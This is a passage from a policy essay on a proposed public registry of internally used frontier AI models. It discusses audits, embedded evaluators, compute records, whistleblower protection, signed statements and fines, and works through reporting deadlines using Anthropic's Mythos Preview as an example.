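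**Audits.** An auditor could compare the public list with the company's own inventory, access logs and internal review approvals. Six large companies have already accepted the idea of outside audits. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that OpenAI's president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives all their reports. The accord doesn't mention a list of models, but an auditor can hardly assess the controls on a company's models without knowing which models it has. An audit could still miss a model that the company had left out of its inventory, especially if the auditor visited once a year and the company chose and paid the firm.

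Evaluators embedded in a company would be more likely than outside ones to hear about an unlisted model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

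Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

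These are serious objections to relying on METR's judgment of how dangerous a model is, but they matter less for a registry. Evaluators would only have to determine whether staff were using an unlisted model, which takes little judgment and far less time than the eleven weeks METR spent on the pace of research. An evaluator who fears losing access may still keep quiet about an omission. The law could reduce that pressure by guaranteeing access, letting a regulator choose the evaluators, and allowing them to report omissions without the company's permission. Even then, evaluators could miss a project kept in a separate building, and companies without evaluators would not be checked this way.

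Auditors could use computing records to check whether a company had registered all its models. Training and running a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, which leaves traces in electricity bills, cloud contracts and the company's scheduling software. An auditor could add up the computing power that went to registered models and ask what the rest was for. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report what share of their internal AI use runs on internally deployed models. If a company reported 40% but had registered no models, either the figure or the registry would be wrong. Kwon and Casper also suggest that companies keep auditable records of how they modify their systems, which would show when a supposedly old model had become a new one. Computing records show how much computing power was used, but not always what it was used for. They would help auditors find a large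 model that many people use, but would be much less useful for finding a small, efficient one hidden among thousands of legitimate experiments.

**Whistleblowers.** Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. Any engineer could notice that a model is missing from the registry, so the rules would need to protect all staff and contractors who report an omission. California protects only those with safety duties. The rules might also give whistleblowers a share of any fine. Legal protection does not remove the risk to someone's career, and a small, loyal team may never produce a whistleblower.

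**Signed statements.** Every quarter, a senior officer could sign a statement that the list was complete. Kwon and Casper include personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems among the possible penalties. Most officers facing that liability would ask questions before signing, so it would be harder for them to avoid finding out about unlisted models. But an officer might still not know about a model, and proving that they did would be as hard as proving wilful conduct under the Privacy Act. It would be better to fine the company for any omission, deliberate or not, and to punish officers only if they knew about it.

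The fine also has to be large enough to matter. A daily penalty of 0.01% of annual revenue would cost a company with $500 million in revenue $50,000 a day, compared with the $1,000 a day that New York charges for failing to register. For a laboratory without revenue, the penalty would have to be based on spending. Kwon and Casper also mention barring a company from releasing models until it complies, but that would not affect a company with no plans to release any.

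Whoever runs the registry will need technical staff. Ziosi and colleagues say that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and a registry would draw on the same small pool of experts. At first, the regulator could concentrate on finding missing entries and leave most of the confidential material unread until a question arose. That is not ideal, but it is better than promising to review every entry in full and then approving them without proper scrutiny.

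### A worked example: 42 days of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely for 42 days before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. A registry would have made the model public earlier only if it had required an entry less than 42 days after that use began.

| Rule | Latest date for the public entry | Compared with the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Before wide use begins | 24 February | 42 days sooner |
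| Within 15 days | 11 March | 27 days sooner |
| Quarterly, due at the end of March | 31 March | 7 days sooner |
| Quarterly, due in mid-May | 15 May | 38 days later |
| Within 90 days | 25 May | 48 days later |

Requiring notice before use would give the public the most warning. It would also keep readers from mistaking a running system for a planned one, as they did with the Automated Targeting System notice. But companies would have to disclose models before finishing reviews like the one Anthropic held for Mythos Preview. If a model failed its review, the public list would include a model that nobody used, and competitors would have learned about it needlessly. A company might also rush the review after announcing that it expected the model to pass.

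A quarterly deadline is the easiest to administer, but how much warning it gives depends on when the reporting dates happen to fall. If they were unrelated to the model's schedule, one would have fallen within those 42 days a little less than half the time. A company that could choose its reporting dates might deliberately set them to avoid such a period.

The 15-day rule looks like the best compromise. The public would have known about Mythos Preview 27 days before the announcement and 15 days before the leak, and Anthropic would have had two weeks after its review to prepare a few lines of text. The benefit would vary by model. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for about six months, so the rule would have given the public more than five months' notice. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. If OpenAI's staff had started using it no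 earlier than that, the public would have had only six days' notice.

Short deadlines also matter more as progress speeds up. At the pace METR estimated in November, Anthropic's models gain about 1.2 points on its index in 15 days and about 7.3 points in 90 days. The 90-day gain is nearly as large as the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

Under the 15-day rule, the public entry might have looked like this:

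| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic |
| Registered name | Anthropic model 2026-1 |
| Status | Staff are using this model now. It is not on general release. |
| In wide staff use since | 24 February 2026 |
| Outside access | Selected research customers |
| Relation to earlier entries | New model, not a version of a registered one |
| Types of work | AI research; coding |
| Review before wide use | Yes |
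| Withheld | Comparison with public models, until 9 June 2026 |
| Filed | 11 March 2026, signed by a responsible officer |

The dates of use and the review are real. The types of work are an assumption based on how Anthropic describes its use of later models, and the line on outside access relies on the forum post that says a few customers had the model before the announcement. Anthropic would have known the correct answers, and the officer who signed the entry would have been responsible for them.

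Someone who read this entry on 11 March would not have learned that the model was far above the previous trend or unusually good at finding security flaws. But a legislator could have asked Anthropic what model 2026-1 was for and who had reviewed it, and a regulator could have demanded the safety case by 25 March, the day before the leak.
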